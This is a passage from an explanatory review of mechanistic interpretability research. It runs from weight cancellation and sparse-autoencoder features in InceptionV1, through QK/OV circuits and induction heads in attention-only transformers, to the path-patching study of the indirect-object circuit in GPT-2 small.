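| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
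| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Fine texture raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others. Its expanded weight adds these two effects, +1 and −1, although they never occur together.

*Visualizing Weights* shows the same thing in the trained network. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but this influence almost vanishes in the expanded weights from 89 to 345. Someone who saw only those weights would conclude that neuron 345 was insensitive to high-frequency texture.

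This kind of cancellation probably affects other neurons besides boundary detectors. The first layer of InceptionV1 has pairs of edge filters with opposite weights, and neurons in the second layer add both filters in a pair to detect an edge whichever side is darker. The *Overview* calls this "union over cases". By the arithmetic above, expanding such a neuron's weights back to the pixels would cancel the pair, even though the neuron is only two layers deep.

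Expanded weights can also be informative. Neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs are five neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these connections detect the absence of colour in the centre. However, a small expanded weight can result from either a negligible influence or two large influences of opposite sign that cancel, and the weight alone does not distinguish these cases.

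### Recovering the lost influence

Voss and colleagues propose three remedies, which they leave for a future article. One is to find the best case, the largest gradient that any input could produce between two neurons. A gradient is how much an output changes per unit of a small change in an input. For H the best case is +1, when the textured-left detector is on and the smooth-left detector is off. A researcher can get an upper limit from the weights alone by adding up the positive paths and ignoring the negative ones, but she still wouldn't know whether any image produces that combination, or how often. To find the inhibition, she would also need to look for the worst case.

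As a related precaution, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* treats positive and negative influences separately. It acknowledges that removing the nonlinearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but argues that the result still indicates what would have happened if the neurons in between had fired.

Another remedy is to take the gradient on a particular image. The image determines which ReLUs are on, and with those settings fixed the network is linear. The gradient for H is then +1 on the input (3, 1) and −1 on (1, 3), and each value is exact for its own input. Fixing the ReLU settings is the counterpart of freezing an attention pattern.

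The last remedy is to collect gradients from many images and factor them into a few recurring cases. In the example, the gradients for H and L are (1, −1) on some images and (−1, 1) on others. Factoring could recover both cases, but a simple average would again be zero if they were equally common.

The last two methods need images, so their results depend on the images the researcher chose. Across a ReLU, she can therefore make either a conditional statement about every input or an exact one about the inputs she ran, much as someone reading an attention head can.

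### Layers too narrow to label

Reading one layer at a time, without skipping a ReLU, would avoid the cancellation. This is difficult at InceptionV1's bottlenecks, such as the 32 channels before the 5 by 5 kernels of mixed3b, because their channels are often polysemantic, which leaves one end of the exact weights without a usable label. Skipping over the bottleneck gives a researcher labels at both ends, but the weights are then only approximate.

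For the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, the expanded kernel from input channel c to output channel o is

W(c → o) = Σ_b R(c, b) K(b → o)

where R(c, b) is the single weight from c to bottleneck channel b, and K(b → o) is the 5 by 5 kernel from b to o. The sum runs over 32 bottleneck channels, so an output neuron's 256 expanded kernels are all blends of the same 32. Some of the order that a reader sees in expanded kernels may come from this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that a similar bottleneck before mixed3a may partly explain why its two texture clusters came out so cleanly, although it found similar clusters in networks without one.

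The skipped ReLU can also make inhibition look stronger than it is. Suppose a bottleneck channel computes ReLU(C − F), where C is evidence of a curve and F is evidence of fur, and passes the result on with a weight of 1, so the expanded weight from fur is −1. On a patch with F = 5 and C = 0, the expanded weights predict a contribution of −5, but the true contribution is 0. Fur can cancel evidence of a curve in that channel, but it can't push the channel's output below 0. The same caution applies to the negative arcs in the curve detectors' kernels, which were also computed by skipping a bottleneck.

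### The weights nobody inspects

The interactive diagrams in the *Overview* show each neuron's weights to the 50 neurons in the previous layer that it is most connected to. A neuron in mixed3b has 256 input channels, so its diagram leaves out 206. If all inputs were equally active, 200 weights of 0.05 would contribute the same total as ten weights of 1. Inputs in a real network usually aren't equally active, and small weights of opposite sign may offset one another, so the combined effect of the omitted weights is hard to guess.

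Voss and colleagues suspect that polysemantic neurons make small weights more important. If a neuron has a minor second meaning, many small weights may encode it, and a reader who follows only the largest weights will miss it. They hope that networks with fewer small weights would be easier to understand, but say it is speculative whether conclusions from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

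Factoring the weights covers all the channels at once, but the basic version puts boundary detectors for both directions of frequency change into one component. That component is as hard to interpret as a polysemantic neuron.

### Stripes in the last layers

In mixed3b, the arc in a curve detector's kernel shows which curve the neuron responds to. Near the end of the network, horizontal stripes called weight banding make the kernels look much alike, so they reveal far less about individual neurons. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) links the stripes to global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this operation to replace the fully connected layers at the end of an image network. It has no weights to train and, in the paper's words, "sums out the spatial information".

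Averaging discards information about whether an activation came from the top or the bottom of the image. *Weight Banding* hypothesizes that the last kernels preserve some of this information by encoding which features lie above which others. A stripe has the same weight along a row, so the result depends on vertical but not horizontal position.

To test this, the researchers built a simple network that ended in global average pooling and trained it on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. It reliably developed stripes in its last layer and usually in the two before it. They then retrained it with one change at a time:

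| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn every photograph by 90 degrees | The stripes become vertical |
| Remove the pooling, so that the final layer receives all 49 grid positions separately | No stripes |
| Average along each row only, which keeps vertical position | No stripes in the last layer, but clear ones in the layer before |

The rotation result makes a bug unlikely and links the stripes to photographs having a top and a bottom. Removing the pooling enlarged the final layer 49-fold, from about half a million weights to about 25 million, and the network overfitted its training images. The result for averaging along rows surprised the researchers, and the hypothesis doesn't easily explain it, because that network had less need to encode vertical position in its kernels.

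Retraining InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 on rotated photographs turned the stripes in all three. Retraining them without the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. AlexNet, which has no such pooling, has no stripes, and the weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with vertical position. The evidence that pooling causes the stripes is good, except in VGG19, but the evidence for why it does is weaker.

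### The missing curve detectors

The cases so far concern weights between neurons that researchers could label, but other features have no neuron of their own. *Curve Detectors* stated that the ten curve neurons "collectively span all orientations", although its plots showed gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) studied the same neurons with sparse autoencoders.

The autoencoder for mixed3b covered the 5 by 5 branch and had eight features for every neuron. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits researchers had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps in orientation. The network represents curves at those orientations through combinations of neurons, which a researcher who studies one neuron at a time will miss.

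The autoencoder also split neurons with mixed meanings into separate features. Neuron 359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, split mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the method had failed to separate this last feature, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. Neuron 376, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists as an object boundary detector, appeared to split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

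This leaves the earlier reading of the ten curve neurons intact, since their kernels still contain the arcs that the researchers described, but those neurons are only part of how mixed3b represents curves. A later neuron that depends on a curve in one of the gaps must receive it through several neurons, possibly through weights so small that no one has looked at them. Gorton presents the work as a very early report and gives examples without trying to show systematically that they are typical.

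A single feature in mixed3b can connect to the previous layer through kernels of several sizes. Gorton had first assumed that each feature would stay within the branch whose kernel size suited it best, but after training on all of mixed3b, Gorton found that even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 by 5 branch. The 5 by 5 kernel therefore shows only part of such a feature's connection to the previous layer.

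It is also uncertain how many curve detectors were missing. *Structuring Sparsity* tested how well different methods recover known circles, spheres and other shapes from artificial data. Its block-sparse featurizers recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of a shape. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it scattered each shape over several features. If the curves in InceptionV1 form one continuous circle, the number of curve features an autoencoder finds may depend as much on its settings as on the network.

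### Weights between features

Once features are combinations of neurons, a researcher can still compute a kernel between them. For feature a in one layer and feature b in the next,

W(a → b) = Σ_i Σ_j d_a(i) W(i → j) e_b(j)

where d_a(i) is the amount that feature a contributes to neuron i, and e_b(j) is the weight of neuron j in detecting feature b. The result is still one small grid that applies at every position. But every neuron j passes its sum through a ReLU before the autoencoder combines the neurons, and the formula ignores all of these ReLUs. A kernel that leads to a single neuron gives its exact contribution to that neuron's sum. A kernel that leads to a feature is an approximation even between adjacent layers, and opposite effects can cancel in it as they do for neuron 345.

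Researchers appear to have done little of this in convolutional networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives a version of the formula. It also describes a method based on activations, which removes a feature's most related activation vector, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the feature closest to that vector. In the paper's circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The paper does not say which method produced these connections, and it shows no kernels. The face feature is another union over cases, here left-facing and right-facing animals, so expanded weights that reach back past it could cancel.

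Other recent tools also start from activations. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, learned features jointly from rotated and reflected versions of the same images. The method sorted the features of mixed3b into families by how they respond to rotation and reflection, which the Circuits researchers had done by hand. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which extracts circuits from vision transformers, notes that methods based on sparse autoencoders tend to describe individual inputs. It adds that a reliable overall picture of how the features interact often requires heavy computation over a whole dataset.

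## One-layer and two-layer attention-only language models: circuits read from QK and OV matrices

Researchers could read the curve detectors' kernels because they could name the neurons at both ends. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they had to rethink this approach for language models. The residual stream has no neurons to name. Rotating it, and every weight matrix connected to it to match, leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. An InceptionV1 channel is a natural unit to study because it passes through its own ReLU. The QK circuit is also harder to read because it is bilinear. Each of its weights applies to a pair of numbers, one from each of two positions, so a researcher can't simply list the inputs that excite a unit.

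Because MLP neurons had proved hard to interpret, Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and trained models with one or two attention layers. These models typically have 12 heads per layer, 64-dimensional queries and keys, and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

Only the tokens and attention patterns in such a model can be interpreted directly, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices together to get matrices that relate tokens to tokens. These products are the counterpart of InceptionV1's expanded weights, but an attention-only model has no ReLUs to ignore. Its softmax affects only the attention patterns, which the researchers treated separately.

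### One layer, multiplied out

The token at position i enters the model as a list t_i, which has a 1 in that token's entry and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns this list into a residual stream vector. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream vector into one number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to each other token by about 2.7.

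With no attention layers, the logits are W_U W_E t_i. The prediction depends only on the current token, so the best this model can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Adding one attention layer adds the output of each head h to the residual stream before the unembedding. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

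or, in the tensor notation that also describes a convolution,

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

where Id is the pattern in which each position takes only from itself. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion. The original formula has one factor for each layer, and the expanded one has one term for each path from an input token to the output. On the direct path, the token skips the attention layer. This term often stores bigrams that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each of the other paths runs through one head.

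The same substitution turns the attention scores into a function of tokens:

score of the pair (i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j

Each head now has two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The expanded QK table gives the score between any two tokens. The expanded OV table gives the effect that attending to a given token has on every possible next token. Because t_j has a single 1, multiplying a table by it picks out one column.

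With the attention patterns frozen, each earlier token adds its column of the OV table, multiplied by its attention weight, to the logits.

### Reading a skip-trigram

Together, the tables involve three tokens: the source that the head attends to, the destination it attends from, and the out token, whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it [source]… [destination][out], where the gap can be any length. In "keep… in mind", "keep" is the source, "in" is the destination and "mind" is the out token. A reader can find this skip-trigram without running the model, by looking for a large QK entry for "in" and "keep" and then a large OV entry from "keep" to "mind".

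When Elhage and colleagues searched for large entries, they found that most heads devote a very large part of their capacity to copying. Attending to a token raises that token's own logit, and the QK table restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads partly specialise in words that are a single token after a space but split into several without one. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". From "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises "alph". Other entries take outside knowledge to understand, such as the skip-trigram "Israel… K" followed by "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

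Splitting each skip-trigram between two tables also causes errors. For one head, the effect of source a, destination b and out token c has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Suppose the head gives "keep" a share of 0.6 from "in" and 0.5 from "at", and the OV table adds 4 to "mind" and 3 to "bay". These numbers are made up, but any head that stores both phrases must behave like this:

| Current token | Share on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
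|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head correctly raises "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay", but it also raises "keep… in bay" and "keep… at mind". It can't avoid this because the OV column for "keep" is the same whichever token attends to it. Two heads could separate the phrases, but a model with 12 heads has too few to give every idiom its own. Elhage and colleagues found such "bugs" often and think accepting them probably helps the model overall, though they did not measure how much the bugs reduce accuracy. Still, reading the weights is useful here because the tables let us predict a specific mistake on a phrase that nobody had tried.

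### What the tables leave out

The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. The head has 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights. Multiplying them out makes every number meaningful, but the OV table alone has more than 12,000 times as many numbers as the head has weights. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression or a large database. In their view, the algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody could keep the whole table in mind.

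The matrices are large, and some of their entries can also mislead. One head may have a zero for a phrase that another head already handles, so a small entry doesn't show that the model ignores the phrase. QK scores also aren't comparable between queries, because attention after the softmax depends only on differences between the scores for one destination. Adding 100 to every score in a row of the table changes nothing. Suppose "keep" scores 5 when the destination is "in" and 20 other tokens score 6, but scores 3 when the destination is "at" and 20 others score 0. It gets 2% of the attention from "in" and 50% from "at", despite its higher score from "in". Elhage and colleagues nevertheless compared scores between queries when they built their lists of examples, choosing a source token and picking the destinations with the largest QK entries. The lists are useful for finding behaviour to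 investigate, but they don't establish how strong it is.

Competition for attention also means that a one-layer model is more than a sum of skip-trigrams. For example, a head attending from "in" might give the start of the text a score of 0, "keep" a score of 5 and a third token X a score of 10, with all other scores too low to matter. Attending to "keep" adds 4 to the logit for "mind", while attending to the start or X adds nothing.

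| Earlier text contains | Added to "mind" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "keep" | 3.97 |
| X | 0 |
| both | 0.03 |

A sum of skip-trigrams would add 3.97 in the last row because it adds the effect of "keep" to the effect of X, which is zero. In the head, however, X turns off the effect of "keep". The entries for "keep" don't show this, and neither does the OV column for X, which is all zeros. Someone reading the tables therefore has to consider which tokens tend to occur together, and this depends on the text rather than the weights.

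### A test for copying

A head's expanded OV table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise how much the head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is the expanded OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens. When λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, attending to plural words might raise the logits of other plural words and lower those of singular ones.

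A random matrix tends to have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so a head is unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance. The usual summary divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive. This takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64 by 64 matrix can be used instead of the 50,000 by 50,000 one. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant extent, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables.

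The test can also be wrong about individual tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Added to token 2 | 4 | 5 |

An OV matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 3 gets a perfect copying score, yet attending to token 1 can still lower token 1's logit, because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum (here 4), so a positive sum only shows that a head copies on average. Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonal directly and counted how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures pointed the same way, though the researchers were not sure that any of them captures copying properly. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from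 nearby words, which seems like copying in some sense even though no particular token is repeated.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer reads a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, according to whether the later head's query, key or value matrix reads the earlier head's output. Q-composition and K-composition affect where the later head attends, and V-composition affects what it moves.

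Path expansion treats V-composition differently from the other two. The logits get a new kind of term for each pair of heads,

(A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

which looks exactly like a single head with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. A head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause to read the previous clause's subject. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to anything this simple, because they act inside the softmax.

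Elhage and colleagues measured composition from weights alone by multiplying the matrix the later head reads through by the matrix the earlier head writes through. The product is small if the two matrices use unrelated parts of the residual stream. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Composition | Score for an earlier head h1 and a later head h2 |
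|---|---|
| Q | ‖(W_QK^h2)ᵀ W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |
| K | ‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |
| V | ‖W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_OV^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |

They subtracted from each score the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model they studied in detail, the most prominent pattern was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token.

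Low V-composition scores don't prove that virtual heads are unimportant, since there are 144 of them (12 heads in each layer) and many small effects could add up. Elhage and colleagues checked by running the model several times with its attention patterns frozen. One run kept every head's output out of the residual stream, leaving only the direct path. The next put back the outputs saved from that run, which added the single-head paths but no path through two heads. A further run added the virtual heads. The change in the model's error between runs gave the contribution of each kind of path. The virtual heads contributed little, and the second-layer heads acting individually contributed most of what attention added. The researchers took the list of paths from the weights, but they used activations from running the model on text to decide which paths mattered.

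### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer heads in this pattern induction heads. When A was followed by B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has mentioned Michael Jordan, where the head helps the model continue the next "Michael" with "Jordan" instead of "Jackson".

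A single layer can't do this for arbitrary tokens. Its attention score depends only on the destination token, the source token and perhaps their positions. To choose B, the head needs to know which token came before B, and B's own vector doesn't contain that. The previous-token head supplies it. Let p be a first-layer head that puts all its attention on the previous token. After the first layer, the vector at position j includes

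W_E t_j + W_OV^p W_E t_(j−1)

Part of the vector at B therefore stands for A. Substituting this into the score that the induction head computes for destination i and source j gives, among other terms,

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^p W_E) t_(j−1)

The matrix in brackets also has a row and a column for every token, and it compares the current token with the token before the source. If its entries are large where the two tokens are the same, the head scores a position highly when the token before it matches the current token. This is K-composition, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a key shifted by one token.

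The table follows the head on an arbitrary text in which the numbers stand for tokens. The current token is the second 57.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | low |
| 2 | 57 | start marker | low |
| 3 | 12 | 57 | high |
| 4 | 83 | 12 | low |
| 5 | 57 | 83 | low |

The head attends to position 3, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of 12. When there's no match, the head attends to the start marker and does nothing.

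Unlike a skip-trigram, this rule applies to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The reading also depends on unusually few conditions, because a previous-token head acts like a kernel entry on any text. If the earlier head's attention varied from text to text, the same product of matrices would describe the later head's score only on texts where the earlier head attended to the right place.

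### Checking the mechanism and correcting a diagram

If the explanation is right, both the matching table and the OV table of an induction head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive values in both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this result was circular, since they had picked the heads for their large K-composition. But a large matrix product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour heads that copy.

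They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. Statistics about which words go together are useless on such text, and it looks nothing like the training data. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. This is a better test than the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which they had first used to examine the heads, because a head that had only learned plausible continuations would fail on random tokens.

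After publication, Elhage and colleagues found an error in their code for calculating composition scores, which had made one of the published diagrams wrong. The code treated the order of two matrices as interchangeable when calculating the Frobenius norm of their product. Order doesn't affect the product's nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the norm, since AB can be zero when BA isn't. The code had accidentally measured how much an induction head's query uses the same part of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this measure, which filtered out most other composition.

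The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, and the mistake doesn't affect the eigenvalue and random-token results. But the model contains more composition than it first seemed, and two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, which may let them match more than one token of context. The two-head account is the simplest form of the mechanism and doesn't fully describe the heads in that model.

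### Attention patterns as explanations

Many people took a large share of attention as a sign that a token was important for the output, and critics objected that this was often wrong. Elhage and colleagues argue that the reliability of an attention pattern depends on whether the head acts alone. If it does, the pattern correctly shows which tokens the head's output comes from, and the OV table shows the effect on the logits. When heads compose, any of the three kinds of composition can make the pattern misleading.

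A reader who sees an induction head attend from "Michael" to "Jordan" learns part of why the model predicts "Jordan". But she would probably dismiss the previous-token head as uninteresting, even though the induction head needs it to find "Jordan".

Measuring influence with gradients instead of attention doesn't necessarily help. If p is the share of attention a token receives, the gradient of p with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, gradients therefore assign almost no influence to the earlier "Michael", even though that token determined where the head attended.

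Attention can also be large when little information moves. Some heads attend by default to a token such as the start marker, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before they display a pattern. Their answer to the critics is convincing for models without MLP layers, where they can list every path. It doesn't extend to ordinary language models, where the vector a head attends to may already be the result of many earlier layers.

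### How far the method reaches

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Someone could understand less than the remaining third without them, because many attention heads work together with MLP layers. In the expansion, an MLP layer's nonlinear function sits between its input and output weights and breaks each path through the layer in two. Reading these paths then requires labels for the neurons in the middle, the same problem the Circuits researchers faced with InceptionV1.

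Layer normalisation is easier to handle in a one-layer model than in a two-layer model. Before the first attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could apply it to each token's embedding in advance and then ignore it, as they did for the skip-trigrams. In later layers, they could still trace paths but couldn't easily compare the importance of paths that pass through different layers.

The tables are also simpler because these models add position information only to the input of the queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream. Models that do put it there can build induction heads in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and brings back their position, and the induction head's query then moves that position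 one step forward. This uses Q-composition instead of K-composition, so models with the same induction behaviour can have different circuits.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads in larger models by their behaviour, because MLP layers made the weights much harder to analyse. A head qualifies if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. They studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times.

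Olsson and colleagues mainly asked how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, it rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. This supports the derivation. As a more direct test, they gave one-layer models the missing piece by letting each head mix the key of the previous token into the key of the current one. The modified models also developed in-context learning.

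Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The evidence was weaker for models with MLP layers, and they did not run removal experiments on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. In those models, they showed that some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract things. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but called the evidence for this indirect.

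Later researchers have largely confirmed the basic circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same two steps in a two-layer model with one head per layer. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads appear in training, regardless of model size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found heads with induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

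Both halves of the circuit also matter, as expected from the derivation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for training examples that promote induction heads. The search worked worse when it scored only a head's attention pattern than when it also considered what the head copies. The paper also found that in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, some heads' induction scores fell sharply while others rose. Because heads can compensate for one another in this way, it is risky to infer a head's importance from its weights or from removing only that head.

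The larger claim about in-context learning has needed more revision. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a synthetic prediction task, removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters did badly but stayed above chance. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect. MLP layers also matter. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head from the smallest Pythia model reduced the in-context learning score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer beside it reduced the score by 2.16.

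Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. As *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) summarises their results, function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from a few examples in twelve models, especially the larger ones. This result depends partly on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the harm from removing function-vector heads levels off after the early part of a text, while the harm from removing induction heads grows with position. In two of the models studied, induction heads eventually mattered more. Induction heads therefore seem important for using long contexts, but they do not seem to be the main mechanism behind every kind of in-context learning.

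Nobody has repeated the full two-layer reading on a large model by the same method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the evidence for induction heads in large models as primarily behavioural. Part of the difficulty may be that a head is the wrong unit to analyse. In a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attentional behaviour over several heads that also do other things. If they are right, one head's QK and OV matrices would mix parts of several behaviours, much as one neuron's weights can.

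Another way to extend the method is to index the tables by learned features instead of tokens. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does this with sparse autoencoder features for layer 13 of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, without running the model. The connections are often at least somewhat meaningful, and the OV tables are generally easier to interpret than the QK tables. Researchers have also broken attention scores down into contributions from pairs of learned features, but mainly one prompt at a time.

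## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: a circuit found by intervening on activations

In a language model with MLP layers, a researcher cannot list every path as Elhage and colleagues did, but can pick one thing the model does and search for the parts responsible. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, and about 117 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of 2026.

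Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave". A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

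The model's score on each prompt is its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 11.5, the difference is 3.5, and the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference ignores every other word the model could predict, and the correct name's probability averaged only 49%.

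### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching uses two prompts. For the second, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out one answer. The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the original prompt again, replaces the output of one component, such as a head, with its saved output from the second prompt, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference falls, the component was carrying information the model needed.

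Intervening on a head's output measures its effect through all routes at once. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the second prompt and holding every other head at its original output. MLP layers and layer normalisation compute normally.
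3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the saved one, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

In a made-up model, head A outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second prompt. Head B comes after A and outputs the same number as A. Head C comes after B and outputs 1.5A + 0.5B. The logit difference is 0.5A + B + C.

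| What the researcher replaces | Output of B | Output of C | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A's output everywhere (activation patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only what the logits get from A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Only what B gets from A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only what C gets from A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Activation patching shows that the whole answer depends on A, and path patching divides the effect among three routes. The three drops add up to 3.5 because this model is linear, but in a real transformer the drops need not add up to the total effect.

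To remove a head altogether, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over prompts from the same template that each contained three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, erases what varies between prompts, such as which name the head is carrying, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output.

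### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
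| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From the word after the first "John" to that "John" | Record which name came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
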